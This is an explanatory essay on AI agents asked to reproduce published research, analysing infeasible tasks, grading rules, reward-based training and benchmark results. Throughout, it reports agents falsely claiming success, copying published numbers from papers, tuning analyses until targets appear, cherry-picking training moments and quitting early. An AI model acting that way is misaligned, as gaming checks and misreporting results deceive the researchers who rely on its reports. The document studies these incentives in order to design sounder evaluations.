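# Reproduction tasks for AI agents built on papers with broken code or false claims

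## What a reproduction task is and how a paper can make it impossible

Reproduction means obtaining a paper's reported result again from the same data. It shows whether a published number follows from the paper's data and analysis, but not whether the number is true of the world. It is also slow. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) organised the reproduction of 110 recent articles. Their teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article, including time spent testing whether the results held under other reasonable choices of method.

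Researchers now give this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, in this case a computer on which it can read files, run code and write a report. Some published results are impossible for any agent or person to reproduce, because the data are missing or the paper's own code does not produce the published number. An agent given such a paper can report that it failed or falsely report success.

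### What the agent gets and what it returns

A typical task includes four things: the paper, its replication package (the code, data and instructions released with it), a target result and a computing budget. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, built from 100 machine-learning papers. The agent receives the paper's source text, links to any released materials, and one result to recover. For a paper on tuning vision-language models, that result is an accuracy of 79.42% on a particular test set, which the agent must reach, within a stated tolerance, in an experiment it runs itself. The agent also gets up to 96 hours on an H100 graphics processor. Salunkhe and colleagues base this limit on the experiment that needs the least computing while still supporting the paper's central claim, so that a shortage of computing alone does not cause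 the attempt to fail.

The agent's output differs between studies. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), the agent fills in numbers that were blanked out of a paper's results tables. In REPRO-Bench, a social-science benchmark that *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes, the agent scores a paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4. In RECLAIM, the agent writes a report that describes its experiments, lists its measurements and gives a self-assessment of whether it recovered the target result. An auditor, either a person or a second model, can then grade the run from its logs and files without relying on the agent's report.

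Kohler and colleagues hid the results that agents were supposed to find, because agents in early versions of their system often copied them directly.

### Rerunning, rewriting and replicating

People use "reproduce" to mean at least three tasks. The agent may rerun the original code on the original data. It may have the data but no code, and rewrite the analysis from the paper's description. Or it may test the same claim on new data, which is a separate task called replication. In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) tested agents on replication and found that they could design and run the computations but struggled to find suitable new data.

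What was released with a paper often determines which task an agent can be given. Salunkhe and colleagues classified 687 machine-learning papers from one conference. They found that 33% came with code, data and trained model weights, so an agent only has to run them. Another 44% came without weights, so the agent has to train the model again, and 13% came without code.

A failure means something different in each case. If the authors' own code does not return their number, the likely cause is the package or the machine. If rewritten code does not return it, the methods section may lack detail. Kohler and colleagues tested agents on 48 papers that human reviewers had already reproduced with the authors' code. They traced most of the agents' wrong estimates to underspecified methods in the papers, and fewer to the agents' own mistakes. If a replication fails, the original authors may still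 have computed everything correctly, but on a sample that was misleading by chance. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 164 social-science papers, of which 49.3% gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. This replication rate does not measure how often the papers' original computations can be reproduced.

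### Missing or restricted data and code

One invented paper illustrates all the obstacles that follow. It reports that a school tutoring programme had an effect of 0.18 standard deviations on test scores, and the agent's task is to obtain 0.18. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) allowed effects a margin of 15% either way. With the same tolerance here, any result from 0.153 to 0.207 would pass.

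Suppose the package contains the script but no test scores, because the school authority that owns them forbids sharing. The agent runs the script and gets no results. This task is infeasible because nobody can honestly obtain the stated result from the materials given. A researcher might apply to the authority and eventually get access, but an agent working from a folder of files usually cannot. Salunkhe and colleagues count anything behind a permission request as unavailable.

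The right answer here is an honest report that the agent did not obtain 0.18, which names the missing file and describes where the agent looked. The reason given has to be true as far as the agent could know. An agent that skipped the run and claimed that a file was missing when it was in the next folder would mislead its reader, even though it admitted failure.

False success is a report that the agent reproduced the result when its run did not. An agent with no data can fabricate the result by copying 0.18 from the abstract into its results file, or by making up scores for a few thousand pupils and adjusting them until the regression returns 0.18.

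Missing code is less of an obstacle than missing data, because the agent can write the regression itself. Without the code, the task is infeasible only if the paper also omits something the number depends on, such as a rule for excluding pupils. The human analysts who worked with Miske and colleagues got within the margin for 88.1% of papers when they had both data and code, and for 72.9% when they had only data. The rate fell to 38.1% when the authors had shared no data and the analysts had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources.

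### Code that does not run but can be repaired

The task is feasible if the package includes the test scores, even if the script opens a folder that existed only on the author's laptop and needs an R package that the agent's machine lacks. The first run still produces no result, as it did without the data, but the agent can correct the path, install the R package and get 0.18. An honest report describes the result as reproduced and lists the changes.

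An agent raises a false alarm if it stops at the first error message and declares that a sound paper does not reproduce. The fault lies in the agent's attempt, but the mistake need not involve dishonesty.

Faults of this kind are very common. *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers* reports that the code ran successfully for only 27% of the ecology papers that had shared both data and code. Brodeur and colleagues routinely fixed broken paths and missing packages and did not count them against a paper. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, left such faults in the packages for 54 papers. Anthropic's Claude Code repaired all of them, while OpenAI's Codex produced no answer on 17.8% of the tasks, often because of a missing R package or a path that worked on only one machine. *Automating Computational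 Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) uses R studies that were known to reproduce fully before researchers injected realistic errors, so there is little doubt that a repair exists.

A repair can go far enough to become a different analysis. When a software package would not install, one agent in RECLAIM rebuilt it from source, which is a plain repair. On another paper, the same agent replaced a missing package with its own version without checking that the two behaved alike, and the auditor disqualified the run. In the tutoring example, correcting a file path does not change the estimate, but replacing a missing control variable with a similar one may well change it. A report that leaves out that replacement is misleading even if the estimate comes out at 0.18.

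### Code that runs and returns a different number

Suppose instead that the script runs without errors and prints 0.12, a third below the published effect of 0.18 and well outside the margin. If the agent has only the package and has followed the instructions, it cannot honestly reach 0.18, and the task is infeasible as set. In an honest failure report, the agent gives both the published 0.18 and the 0.12 from the unmodified script, then either explains the cause it found (the data file might hold 3,900 pupils instead of the paper's 4,200) or states that it does not know the cause.

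False success is easier here than with an empty folder, because the agent has something to work on. It can drop two schools, add a control variable and keep trying changes until it gets 0.18, which Alizadeh and colleagues call confirmatory specification search. The final script does print 0.18, so a grader who checks only the number will pass it. More crudely, the agent can report 0.18 without mentioning 0.12, or describe 0.12 as consistent with the paper.

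The agent may have caused the 0.12 itself. Suppose the package holds a raw data file and a cleaned one, and the agent runs the script on the raw file. The correct run would have returned 0.18. If the agent now reports that the paper fails, that is a false alarm, but its wording may be identical to that of the honest failure report above. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to check the logs and files. It also helps greatly to have a ground truth, an independent judgement of whether the paper reproduces, to score the agent's verdict against.

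Even a careful audit cannot always settle why an attempt failed. Salunkhe and colleagues had 76 runs in which an agent ran the experiment faithfully but missed the target. Because they had no human reproduction on the same machines for comparison, they could not tell the agents' errors from ordinary variation between random seeds and hardware. Failures by human analysts are also hard to interpret. Miske and colleagues list several reasons why an attempt can fail even when the original result was reported precisely: data that differ from the original data, a different computing environment, a mistake by the analyst, or too little time spent on troubleshooting.

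Unlike an agent in a sealed test environment, a person can write to a paper's authors for help. Hardwicke and colleagues (2018), in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, checked 1,324 values in 35 articles from the journal *Cognition*. They reproduced every value for 22 articles, but needed the original authors' help for 11 of those. In the other 13, at least one value was still more than 10% off even with that help, although the articles' conclusions did not seem seriously affected. An agent with the materials for those 11 articles and nobody to ask might reasonably have reported that some of them could not be reproduced, which would have been wrong by the ground truth.

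### A false claim whose code returns the printed number

In the last version of the example, the script runs and prints exactly 0.18, but the data file contains many of the tutored pupils twice. With the duplicates removed, the effect is 0.12. The paper's claim of 0.18 is false, but the reproduction task is still feasible because the agent can honestly obtain the stated result from the materials. An agent that reports "reproduced" and stops there has not reported a false success. The best report would confirm that the package returns 0.18 and add that the figure depends on duplicated rows. Whether the agent has any reason to look for duplicates depends on whether it was told to obtain the number or to check the claim.

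Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about 25% of the studies they examined, excluding trivial ones such as broken paths. An article can contain such errors even when every table reproduces exactly. The serious errors included large numbers of duplicated observations and a mislabelled treatment variable, but many of the errors did not affect the conclusions.

The problem also occurs in machine learning. Jessica Hullman's *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* recounts how the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined four political-science papers claiming that machine-learning models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, an older and simpler method. They reproduced the ranking of the models in all four papers, but also found leakage in each, meaning that information from the test data, or a stand-in for the answer, had entered the models' training. After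 they corrected the leakage, the claim held in only one paper. Nobody could have found these errors from the text alone, and an agent that only matched the published numbers would have passed all four.

### How often human attempts fail

Published failure rates vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and he was lenient about large speed-ups, accepting, for example, a 300-fold gain where a paper reported 700-fold. He chose the papers according to his own interests, so his figure measures how well one experienced person could rebuild methods from their descriptions, and some of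 the 93 failures may be due to him rather than the papers.

*An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (2018) examined a random sample of 204 papers from the journal *Science*. The researchers asked the papers' authors for data and code, obtained materials for 44% of the sample, and were able to reproduce the findings of 26%. Both percentages are shares of all 204 papers, so the 26% reflects authors' willingness to share at least as much as the quality of their results.

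Miske and colleagues sampled 600 papers, most of which had no available data. Of the papers they could test, 72.1% reproduced at least approximately and 52.6% precisely. As a share of all 600 papers, the approximate rate was 17.5%. Brodeur and colleagues reproduced 85% of results, but they took their articles from leading journals that require authors to publish data and code, and they consider their rate a likely upper bound.

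By any of these counts, an agent reproducing an ordinary sample of papers would regularly encounter infeasible tasks. Most benchmarks contain few such tasks because their builders keep only papers whose code is public and already runs.

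## What grading rules reward when a result cannot be reproduced

Anyone who grades agents on an ordinary sample of papers has to decide how many points an honest report of failure deserves. Benchmark builders who keep only papers with working code rarely face this decision. If a grader gives no points for admitting failure and sometimes accepts a false claim of success, agents that make false claims will on average outscore agents that don't.

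### When a false success pays

The tutoring paper's package contains no test scores, so the agent can either claim success anyway or admit failure. An accepted reproduction earns 1 point. Let q be the chance that the grader accepts a false success, and c the penalty in points if the grader catches it. Let r be the credit for admitting failure, and s the chance that the grader accepts the admission.

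A false claim earns 1 point with probability q and loses c points with probability 1 − q, so its average score is q − (1 − q)c. An admission earns s × r on average. An agent that maximises its score therefore claims success whenever

q − (1 − q)c > s × r.

Suppose the grader accepts one in five false claims of success, so that q = 0.2. With no credit for admitting failure and no penalty for false claims (r = 0 and c = 0), claiming success scores 0.2 on average and admitting failure scores 0, so the agent does better by making the false claim even though the grader catches most of them. If r stays at 0 and the grader adds a penalty, the average score for claiming success becomes 0.2 − 0.8c, so admitting failure scores higher once c exceeds 0.25.

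Many scoring scales have a minimum of zero, so c = 0 and only the credit for admitting failure can remove the incentive to claim success. The table gives the smallest r at which admitting failure scores at least as high as claiming success, if the grader accepts 80% of justified admissions (s = 0.8).

| Chance of accepting a false success (q) | No penalty | Penalty of 0.25 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
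| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

A small credit for admitting that a result could not be reproduced is enough to discourage false claims of success if the grader catches most of them. If the grader accepts most of them, an admission has to earn nearly as much credit as a reproduction, and better checking would help more than a larger credit.

Training can have the same effect without the agent doing this arithmetic. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent with a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The agent attempts each task eight times, a judge scores the attempts, and training makes attempts that score above the others more likely. Suppose that on an infeasible task the agent honestly reports failure in seven attempts, which score 0, and in the eighth it fabricates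 the result, fools the judge and scores 1. Compared with the average of the other seven attempts, the fabrication scores 1 point higher and each honest attempt scores about 0.14 lower, so training makes fabrication more likely. If all eight attempts are honest, they all score 0 and the agent learns nothing from the task.

If an honest report always earns 0.3, a fabrication that the judge accepts still scores 0.7 more, but one that the judge catches scores 0.3 less. When the judge accepts 20% of fabrications (q = 0.2), fabricating earns 0.1 less on average than reporting honestly, so training makes it rarer over many tasks.

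### When giving up pays

The opposite fault appears on feasible tasks. Suppose the tutoring package does contain the test scores and only a file path is broken. Honest work would succeed with probability p and use time and computing worth e points. Let f be the chance that the grader accepts an unjustified failure report.

An agent that gives up at once earns f × r. An agent that works first earns 1 point if it succeeds and can still report failure if it does not, for an average of p + (1 − p) × f × r − e. Working is better only if

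p × (1 − f × r) > e.

If p = 0.5, e = 0.1 and failure reports earn no credit, the left side is 0.5, which is above e, so the agent works. If a failure report earns as much as a reproduction (r = 1) and the grader accepts nine in ten such reports without checking, the left side falls to 0.05, which is below e, and the agent does better by giving up. The rule also rewards a false alarm from an agent that got 0.12 because it loaded the wrong data file. Looking for the mistake takes time, while reporting that the paper fails earns nearly full marks straight away.

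A credit of 0.3 would avoid both faults in these examples. On the infeasible task, it makes an admission worth 0.24, against 0.2 for a false claim. On the feasible task, the left side is 0.365, well above the effort of working, even with a grader who accepts nine unjustified failure reports in ten. With q = 0.8 and no penalty, though, no credit below 1 makes an admission worth more than a false claim on the infeasible task, and a credit of 1 brings back the incentive to give up. In that case, the grader has to check failure reports as carefully as successes, for instance by looking for the file the agent said was missing.

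### What the argument assumes about training

The calculation shows whether a grading rule rewards lying or honesty, but it cannot predict how often an agent will lie, because it depends on several assumptions about how the score reaches the agent.

The most important assumption in this section is that the score changes the agent's behaviour. Running a finished model once on a benchmark does not change the model. The score has an effect if developers train on the benchmark or on tasks with similar grading, or if they use it to choose between versions of a model. It can also influence the people who run the agent. Someone competing for a place on a leaderboard may rewrite the agent's instructions or publish only its best-scoring runs.

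For training to teach an agent to fabricate results, the tasks must also include some that are infeasible, or at least beyond the agent's ability, since otherwise false success has no advantage over honest work. And the agent must fabricate a result at least occasionally during training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs.

Finally, in this argument the score is the agent's only motive. Developers also train models to be honest and to follow instructions, and either kind of training could outweigh a small gain in points. Falck and colleagues told their agent in its system prompt that fabrication is forbidden and will score 0. An agent may obey even when the judge would have missed a violation. Experiments are needed to find out how closely agents' behavior matches the calculation.

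Agents also stop early even when no grading rule rewards it. In Falck and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's Codex often submitted with more than 40 of its 60 minutes unused, according to a second model that reviewed the runs. Giving large credit for failure reports would strengthen this tendency.

### Benchmarks that assume the paper is right

Siegel and colleagues released CORE-Bench in 2024. The agent runs a paper's code and answers questions about the results. The benchmark includes only papers whose results reproduce. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, Siegel's team saw no need to include irreproducible ones. Recent models have come close to a perfect score.

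Every paper in that selection can be reproduced, so a report of failure is always wrong and giving it no credit is reasonable. But a near-perfect score on CORE-Bench shows only that an agent can run working code, not what it would report about broken code. An agent trained only on such tasks would never see a case where reporting failure was the right answer.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets agents the harder task of rebuilding 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without the authors' code. A model grades each attempt against a rubric of detailed requirements, which the benchmark's builders wrote with the papers' authors. Their best automated judge got an F1 score of 0.83 when tested against human grading, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

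Most of the credit an agent can earn this way does not depend on whether the paper's claim holds. One sample item requires the agent to compute the centre of a set of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts or images) using Euclidean distance, which it can do whatever the experiment shows. Another requires the learning algorithm PPO to earn a higher reward than a second algorithm, SAC, in a particular experiment. If an honest run gives the opposite ranking, the agent loses the credit for that item, even if its work is good and its report is clear.

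Itemised grading reduces the incentive to falsely claim success but does not remove it. Suppose items that require a particular result carry 30% of the weight. An agent that does all the work and honestly reports the opposite result scores 0.7. If it fabricates only the missing results, with a 0.2 chance of fooling the judge and no penalty for being caught, it gains 0.06 on average. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the same fabrication would gain 0.2 on average. However, the 0.7 is awarded only for the work, so an agent that did the same work without mentioning the discrepancy would also score 0.7.

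In RECLAIM, an auditor checks the agent's report against its logs. A copied or hard-coded number scores zero, and reporting a missing artifact earns no credit. Salunkhe and colleagues removed papers with inaccessible materials, so most such reports would be false alarms, and giving credit for them would mainly reward agents that had not looked properly. But an agent that has found no route to the result scores zero whether it says so or is caught cheating (r = c = 0 in the notation above), so any chance of fooling the auditor gives a false claim the higher expected score. The audit reduces this incentive by keeping q low. Salunkhe and colleagues tested finished models, so RECLAIM's scoring did not train the agents they report on.

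### A contest that pays for falsification

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, ran an open challenge to reproduce papers from the machine-learning conference ICML. Participants had their own agents work on a paper and published the results as a logbook, with one page for each of the paper's main claims. A language model called the Logbook Judge then graded each claim.

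Under Hugging Face's rules (2026), a full reproduction or a full falsification earns 2 points, a toy-scale reproduction earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A commenter's recount, posted below a message by the runner-up, ProCreations, matches these rules. The leader had 1,770 verified claims, 160 falsified and 3 at toy scale, for a total of 3,540 + 320 + 3 = 3,863 points. Another 8 inconclusive claims earned nothing.

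An agent that files a falsification is reporting that the paper's claim is wrong, which is a stronger statement than an honest failure report, where the agent may say only that it could not test the claim. In the tutoring example, an agent that runs the complete package and gets 0.12 could file a falsification and earn full marks. An agent that finds no test scores and says so has an inconclusive result and earns nothing. The rule therefore rewards a falsification as much as a success and gives no credit for an inconclusive result, even if both reports are equally honest.

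Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide written for the agents, gives that second agent an alternative to making a false claim or scoring zero. The organisers require an attempt even if no code or data are available. When the real experiment is impossible, the agent may run a toy version if it labels it as one and states the obstacle. The agent could invent scores for a few hundred pupils, run the script on them and say plainly what it did, which might earn half marks. If the judge always accepts such an entry, a false claim of full success has a higher expected score only when its chance of acceptance is above 0.5. If the only alternative were zero, any chance of acceptance would favour the false claim.

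Half marks may be given for very little evidence. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena worked on a paper about where deception emerges while models train by reinforcement learning. In the logbook, JIghomena reported a commercial model's answers to five problems from a mathematics benchmark, two of them correct, and estimated that this work would earn two toy-scale points. Because the model was already trained, its five answers show almost nothing about how deception develops in training. The estimate was the participant's, not the judge's, but it shows how a points rule can encourage people to seek credit for work that barely tests a paper's claims.

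Equal credit for falsification means that an agent that runs the experiment properly and finds a claim false loses nothing by reporting it. ProCreations had 267 falsified claims, against the leader's 160, and lost no points for them. According to the commenter's recount, 2 points of the 58-point gap between the two came from a difference in the maximum they could earn, and the rest came from toy-scale and inconclusive results.

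The risk is that a falsification can take much less work than a reproduction. One entry from ProCreations' account, *Falsification logbook*, marks all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning as false. The scripts ran in a few seconds and queried no model, because they only recomputed figures from the paper's own tables and charts. One claim was that accuracy fell by 39.7%. The logbook calculates a fall of 39.7 percentage points, which is 60.4% of the starting value. If that is right, the claim is wrong as worded, which is useful to know, but accuracy still fell, and by more in relative terms than claimed. If the judge accepted all six verdicts, the entry earned 12 points, the same as six full experiments would.

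A wrong falsification also earns the full reward if the judge accepts it. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the judge was instructed not to trust a logbook's self-assessment and that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification. Some failed this second check, according to a summary of the post by Abid (2026), *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) lists a separate award of $500 in computing credits for the best falsification or negative result, open only to entrants who published the full record of their agent's session. People reviewed the logbooks before confirming any prize winner. These checks make an unjustified negative verdict less likely to be rewarded, without reducing the reward for a justified one.

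### Training on a rubric: Replica and Faraday

The contest's points could influence participants, but they were not used directly to train a model. Falck and colleagues at the AI company Inherent did train one on reproduction tasks. Their collection, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. They trained the model on 242 tasks and kept 68 for testing. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour and one-seventh of an H200 graphics processor to recreate the figure by running experiments. It may not download the original paper or use its original code. Falck and colleagues call this replication, but it is mostly reproduction with rewritten code, often on a smaller scale.

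The agent they trained, Faraday, is a model with 27 billion parameters that plans the experiments and directs Codex, a much larger coding agent, to write the programs. Its reward comes from a judge with a separate rubric for each task. Claude Opus 4.7 writes the rubric without seeing the original figure, so that it concentrates on the paper's claim instead of exact values. A second model then spends ten minutes with the agent's code, its full session record and the original figure, and may run the code again. It gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five points:

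- how closely the figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- whether the agent used its time and computing well
- whether the agent behaved with integrity

The reward is the average of the five scores. Later in training, Falck and colleagues also averaged three separate judgements. Faraday was never shown the rubric.

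Under this reward, an agent can get at least partial credit for a negative result. Falck and colleagues print three rubrics chosen at random, and all three distinguish discrepancies the agent admits from those it ignores. In the rubric for a paper on how language models learn facts, an agent can receive full marks for the claim if it reproduces most of the pattern and clearly flags the part that did not appear. It receives zero if its figure contradicts the claim and it does not say so.

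Another rubric covers a 2002 paper on LSTMs, a type of neural network with a memory. The paper claims that extra connections from the memory to the gates let the network learn precise timing with less training. An agent whose results differ because it scaled the experiment down can still get full marks for a proper comparison with a clear caveat. None of the three rubrics gives the score for an agent that runs the experiment well, finds that the claim is false and says so. The full-mark examples cover a partial failure, or a difference that the agent attributes to its smaller experiment.

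Even if the judge gave such an agent nothing for the claim, full marks on the other four scores would give it an average of 0.8. An agent that fabricates a convincing figure scores 1 if it fools the judge. If the judge catches it, suppose it gets full marks for resemblance and zero for everything else, an average of 0.2. Fabrication then gives a higher expected score only if it fools the judge more than 75% of the time. These marks are assumptions, but they show why rewarding sound work gives an agent much less reason to fabricate than rewarding a matching number.

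The reward is less protective against an agent that runs real experiments and keeps adjusting them until the expected result appears. Under the rubric on learning facts, the judge should treat tuning the learning rate or the number of training steps to make the expected pattern visible as a sign of effort. This is ordinary debugging when the paper is right, but the agent also earns marks for it when the claim is false, and the tuning is then the specification search that Alizadeh and colleagues warn about.

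The same tension appears in a prompt that Falck and colleagues developed to see whether better instructions could bring Codex up to Faraday's level. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the instructions after reading Codex's runs and the judge's feedback. The final version includes the line "an honest miss scores far better than a manufactured match" and forbids choosing seeds or stopping points that recover the paper's result. It also instructs Codex to treat the setup as wrong, and fix it, if two conditions look identical where the paper's differ. That is good advice for a sound paper, but if the paper's claim is false, the agent would search its own work for a fault that isn't there. The prompt reflects only Claude's interpretation of what the judge rewarded, and it barely improved Codex's scores.

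By the judge's scores, Faraday beat both Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks, but it roughly matched Claude on the integrity score alone. In one training task, Faraday's coding agent could not get a network to learn and began setting the network's values by hand. Faraday stopped this and found a way to train the network properly. On the same task, Codex working alone steered the network towards the expected behaviour, then picked a favourable moment in training to show. Falck and colleagues chose this example from the runs where Faraday's lead was largest, so it is not typical.

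The judge is also an uncertain measure of quality. On ten tasks where it disagreed strongly with a simpler judge, its rankings of the attempts correlated only weakly with those of human experts (0.19), and the experts' rankings correlated only weakly with one another (0.30). Neither figure measures how often the judge would accept a false success, which is the q that matters for the incentive.

Falck and colleagues acknowledge that they largely avoided papers that do not reproduce by choosing well-regarded and highly cited ones. They estimate that three major conferences could supply 36,000 new tasks a year. Some of those results would inevitably fail to reproduce, and they write that training at that scale would need judges that can recognise this and agents that test for it and report it honestly. For now, they do not treat any of Faraday's failures as evidence against a paper, because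 Faraday also failed to reproduce some results they are confident are sound.

One of their experiments comes close to a test of false claims. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite ten papers so that the text, caption and target figure made a different claim, usually the reverse of the original. For example, a paper that had found that pre-training helped predict the properties of materials now reported that it made predictions worse. If the original finding was right, an agent that ran the experiment honestly should usually get results that contradict the rewritten paper, and the best answer would be a well-supported report that the claim failed. Faraday outscored Codex on 19 of 20 rewritten tasks, ten of which moved the original claim to new data instead. Falck and colleagues present this as tentative evidence of a capacity for innovation, but caution that they never validated the judge on such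 tasks. The judge compared each attempt with a figure showing the altered claim, so a higher score could mean that Faraday did the better experiment or that it came closer to a result that is probably false.

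## Controlled tests on tasks known to be impossible

A grading rule can reward false claims of success even if no agent exploits it. To measure how often agents do, experimenters need tasks whose results they already know cannot be reproduced. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten such tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench, the benchmark they used to study social-science papers. When given only the replication package, both agents they tested reported every time that the data were missing. They did so less reliably when they could also read the paper.

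### How the benchmark sets the right answer

SocSci-Repro-Bench covers 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The researchers ran each paper's code by hand three times and kept a result only if all three runs matched the published result. For example, they dropped a question about vaccine misinformation on Facebook because their runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. From the remaining results, they wrote between two and seven tasks per paper, 221 in total. In most tasks, the agent has to report a coefficient or something it can read off a plot.

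The right answer to each of the ten infeasible tasks is "No Data". One task comes from a study of people who cheat on surveys. The package contains the German sample but not the American one, so an agent can find the share of Germans who cheated (0.236) but not the share of Americans. Another comes from a study of sexist comments in teams. The available files let an agent compute the average correlation between partners' expressions of joy (0.133), but not how sexism changed the partners' emotional synchrony.

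The wording of the tasks makes it easy to admit failure. The infeasible tasks that Alizadeh and colleagues print as examples all end with an instruction to report "No Data" if the data are lacking. The feasible question about German respondents ends the same way, so the instruction doesn't reveal which tasks are infeasible. But someone who asks an agent to reproduce a table will seldom include such an instruction, and agents may well admit failure less often without it.

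The benchmark also tests only one obstacle, missing data. The researchers kept only results that matched the paper, which removed every case like the tutoring package that prints 0.12 where the paper has 0.18.

### Results with and without the paper

Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, each went through all the tasks three times. Both answered "No Data" on all ten infeasible tasks in every run. The agents had no web access or memory of earlier runs, and the researchers had removed titles, authors' names and saved results from the packages.

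The researchers then repeated the test with a PDF of the original paper in each folder. Accuracy on the infeasible tasks fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex.

In another set of runs, the agents had the PDF and a new prompt, written as if by the project's principal investigator. Its instructions were to explore defensible alternative analyses and select the results that "most closely align with the analyses reported in the original paper". It also included a statement that the agent had already given a best-guess answer to every task, which implies that every task has an answer. With this confirmatory prompt, accuracy on the infeasible tasks was 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex.

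Alizadeh and colleagues think that the agents took the missing numbers from the paper. In the survey example, an agent without the American data could still find the American cheating rate in the PDF. This explanation fits the results, since neither agent gave a number on these tasks when it didn't have the paper. However, the researchers don't say how many of the wrong answers were identical to the printed figure.

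The tests scored only the agents' answers, although each agent also had to keep a log of errors and of whether the reproduction had succeeded. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the agent's whole record was misleading. For example, an agent could have copied the American rate but written in its log that the data were missing. Claude Code's standard prompt told it to answer strictly from its own reproduced outputs, so copying a number broke an explicit instruction. Codex's prompt did not include that instruction, which is one reason not to read these figures as a ranking of the two agents' honesty.

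### Separating the prompt from the paper

According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the confirmatory prompt lowered accuracy on infeasible tasks from 100.0% to 70.0% for Claude Code and from 90.0% to 60.0% for Codex. The two starting figures come from different conditions, Claude Code's from runs without the paper and Codex's from runs with it. This mismatch appears in both a March 2026 draft, *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, and the June version.

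The agents had the PDF in the confirmatory runs, so those runs should be compared with the runs that used the PDF alone. In that comparison, Codex's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 60.0%, but Claude Code's rose from 63.3% to 70.0%. The claim that the prompt made both agents abandon correct diagnoses therefore holds only for Codex. Claude Code lost more accuracy with the paper alone than with the paper and the prompt together.

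Each percentage is based on only 30 answers per condition, from ten tasks run three times, so one answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. The table gives the counts behind the percentages and 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's method), which show roughly what range of true rates would fit each result. The narrower interval treats all 30 answers as independent. The wider one assumes an agent always handles the same task the same way, so only the ten tasks count as separate evidence. The right width is probably between the two.

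| Agent and condition | Correct answers | Interval from 30 answers | Interval from 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no paper | 30 of 30 | 89–100% | 72–100% |
| Claude Code, paper | 19 of 30 | 46–78% | 34–85% |
| Claude Code, paper and confirmatory prompt | 21 of 30 | 52–83% | 40–89% |
| Codex, no paper | 30 of 30 | 89–100% | 72–100% |
| Codex, paper | 27 of 30 | 74–97% | 60–98% |
| Codex, paper and confirmatory prompt | 18 of 30 | 42–75% | 31–83% |

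Claude Code gave only two more correct answers under the confirmatory prompt, which is no evidence that the prompt helped. Codex's score fell from 100% to 90% when it received the paper, a difference of three answers, and all three could come from a single task that it got wrong in every run.

The drop in Claude Code's accuracy after it received the paper is harder to dismiss. It went from no wrong answers to 11, and each task can account for at most three, so at least four of the ten tasks were affected. Codex's drop is also sizeable, with nine fewer correct answers under the confirmatory prompt. If all 30 answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 1.5% of the time. But the nine answers could come from as few as three tasks, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

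I would not put much weight on any exact rate here.

The results support the narrower conclusion that seeing the paper led Claude Code to report numbers it could not have computed, and that the confirmatory prompt probably made Codex do so more often.

### The same prompt on feasible tasks

On the benchmark as a whole, the confirmatory prompt looks like an improvement. Codex produced no answer on 17.8% of the 221 tasks without either the paper or the prompt, 12.2% with the paper alone, and 0.5% with both, so the prompt accounts for about two-thirds of the drop. Codex's overall accuracy in the same three conditions was 62.1%, 65.4% and 74.1%. Claude Code always produced an answer, and its overall accuracy stayed between 93.4% and 94.5%.

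Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that an agent with a target to reach keeps working through errors. That would help, since giving up on a sound package can lead to a false alarm. But the benchmark cannot distinguish persistence from copying. The right answer to every feasible task is the published number, so an agent that copies it from the PDF gets full marks. Codex gave numbers in 12 of its 30 answers on tasks with no data, and it may have done the same on some feasible tasks where its code would not run.

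In a second test, the same researchers ran both agents on 54 social-science tasks from CORE-Bench, where titles, authors and links to the papers are normally visible. Both scored 100%. After the researchers removed this information, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%, and Codex, which had previously answered every task, gave no answer on 16.7%. Removing an author's name should not stop a script from running, unless the edit itself broke something. The results therefore give some support to the researchers' concern that the agents had been looking up or inferring some answers instead of computing them.

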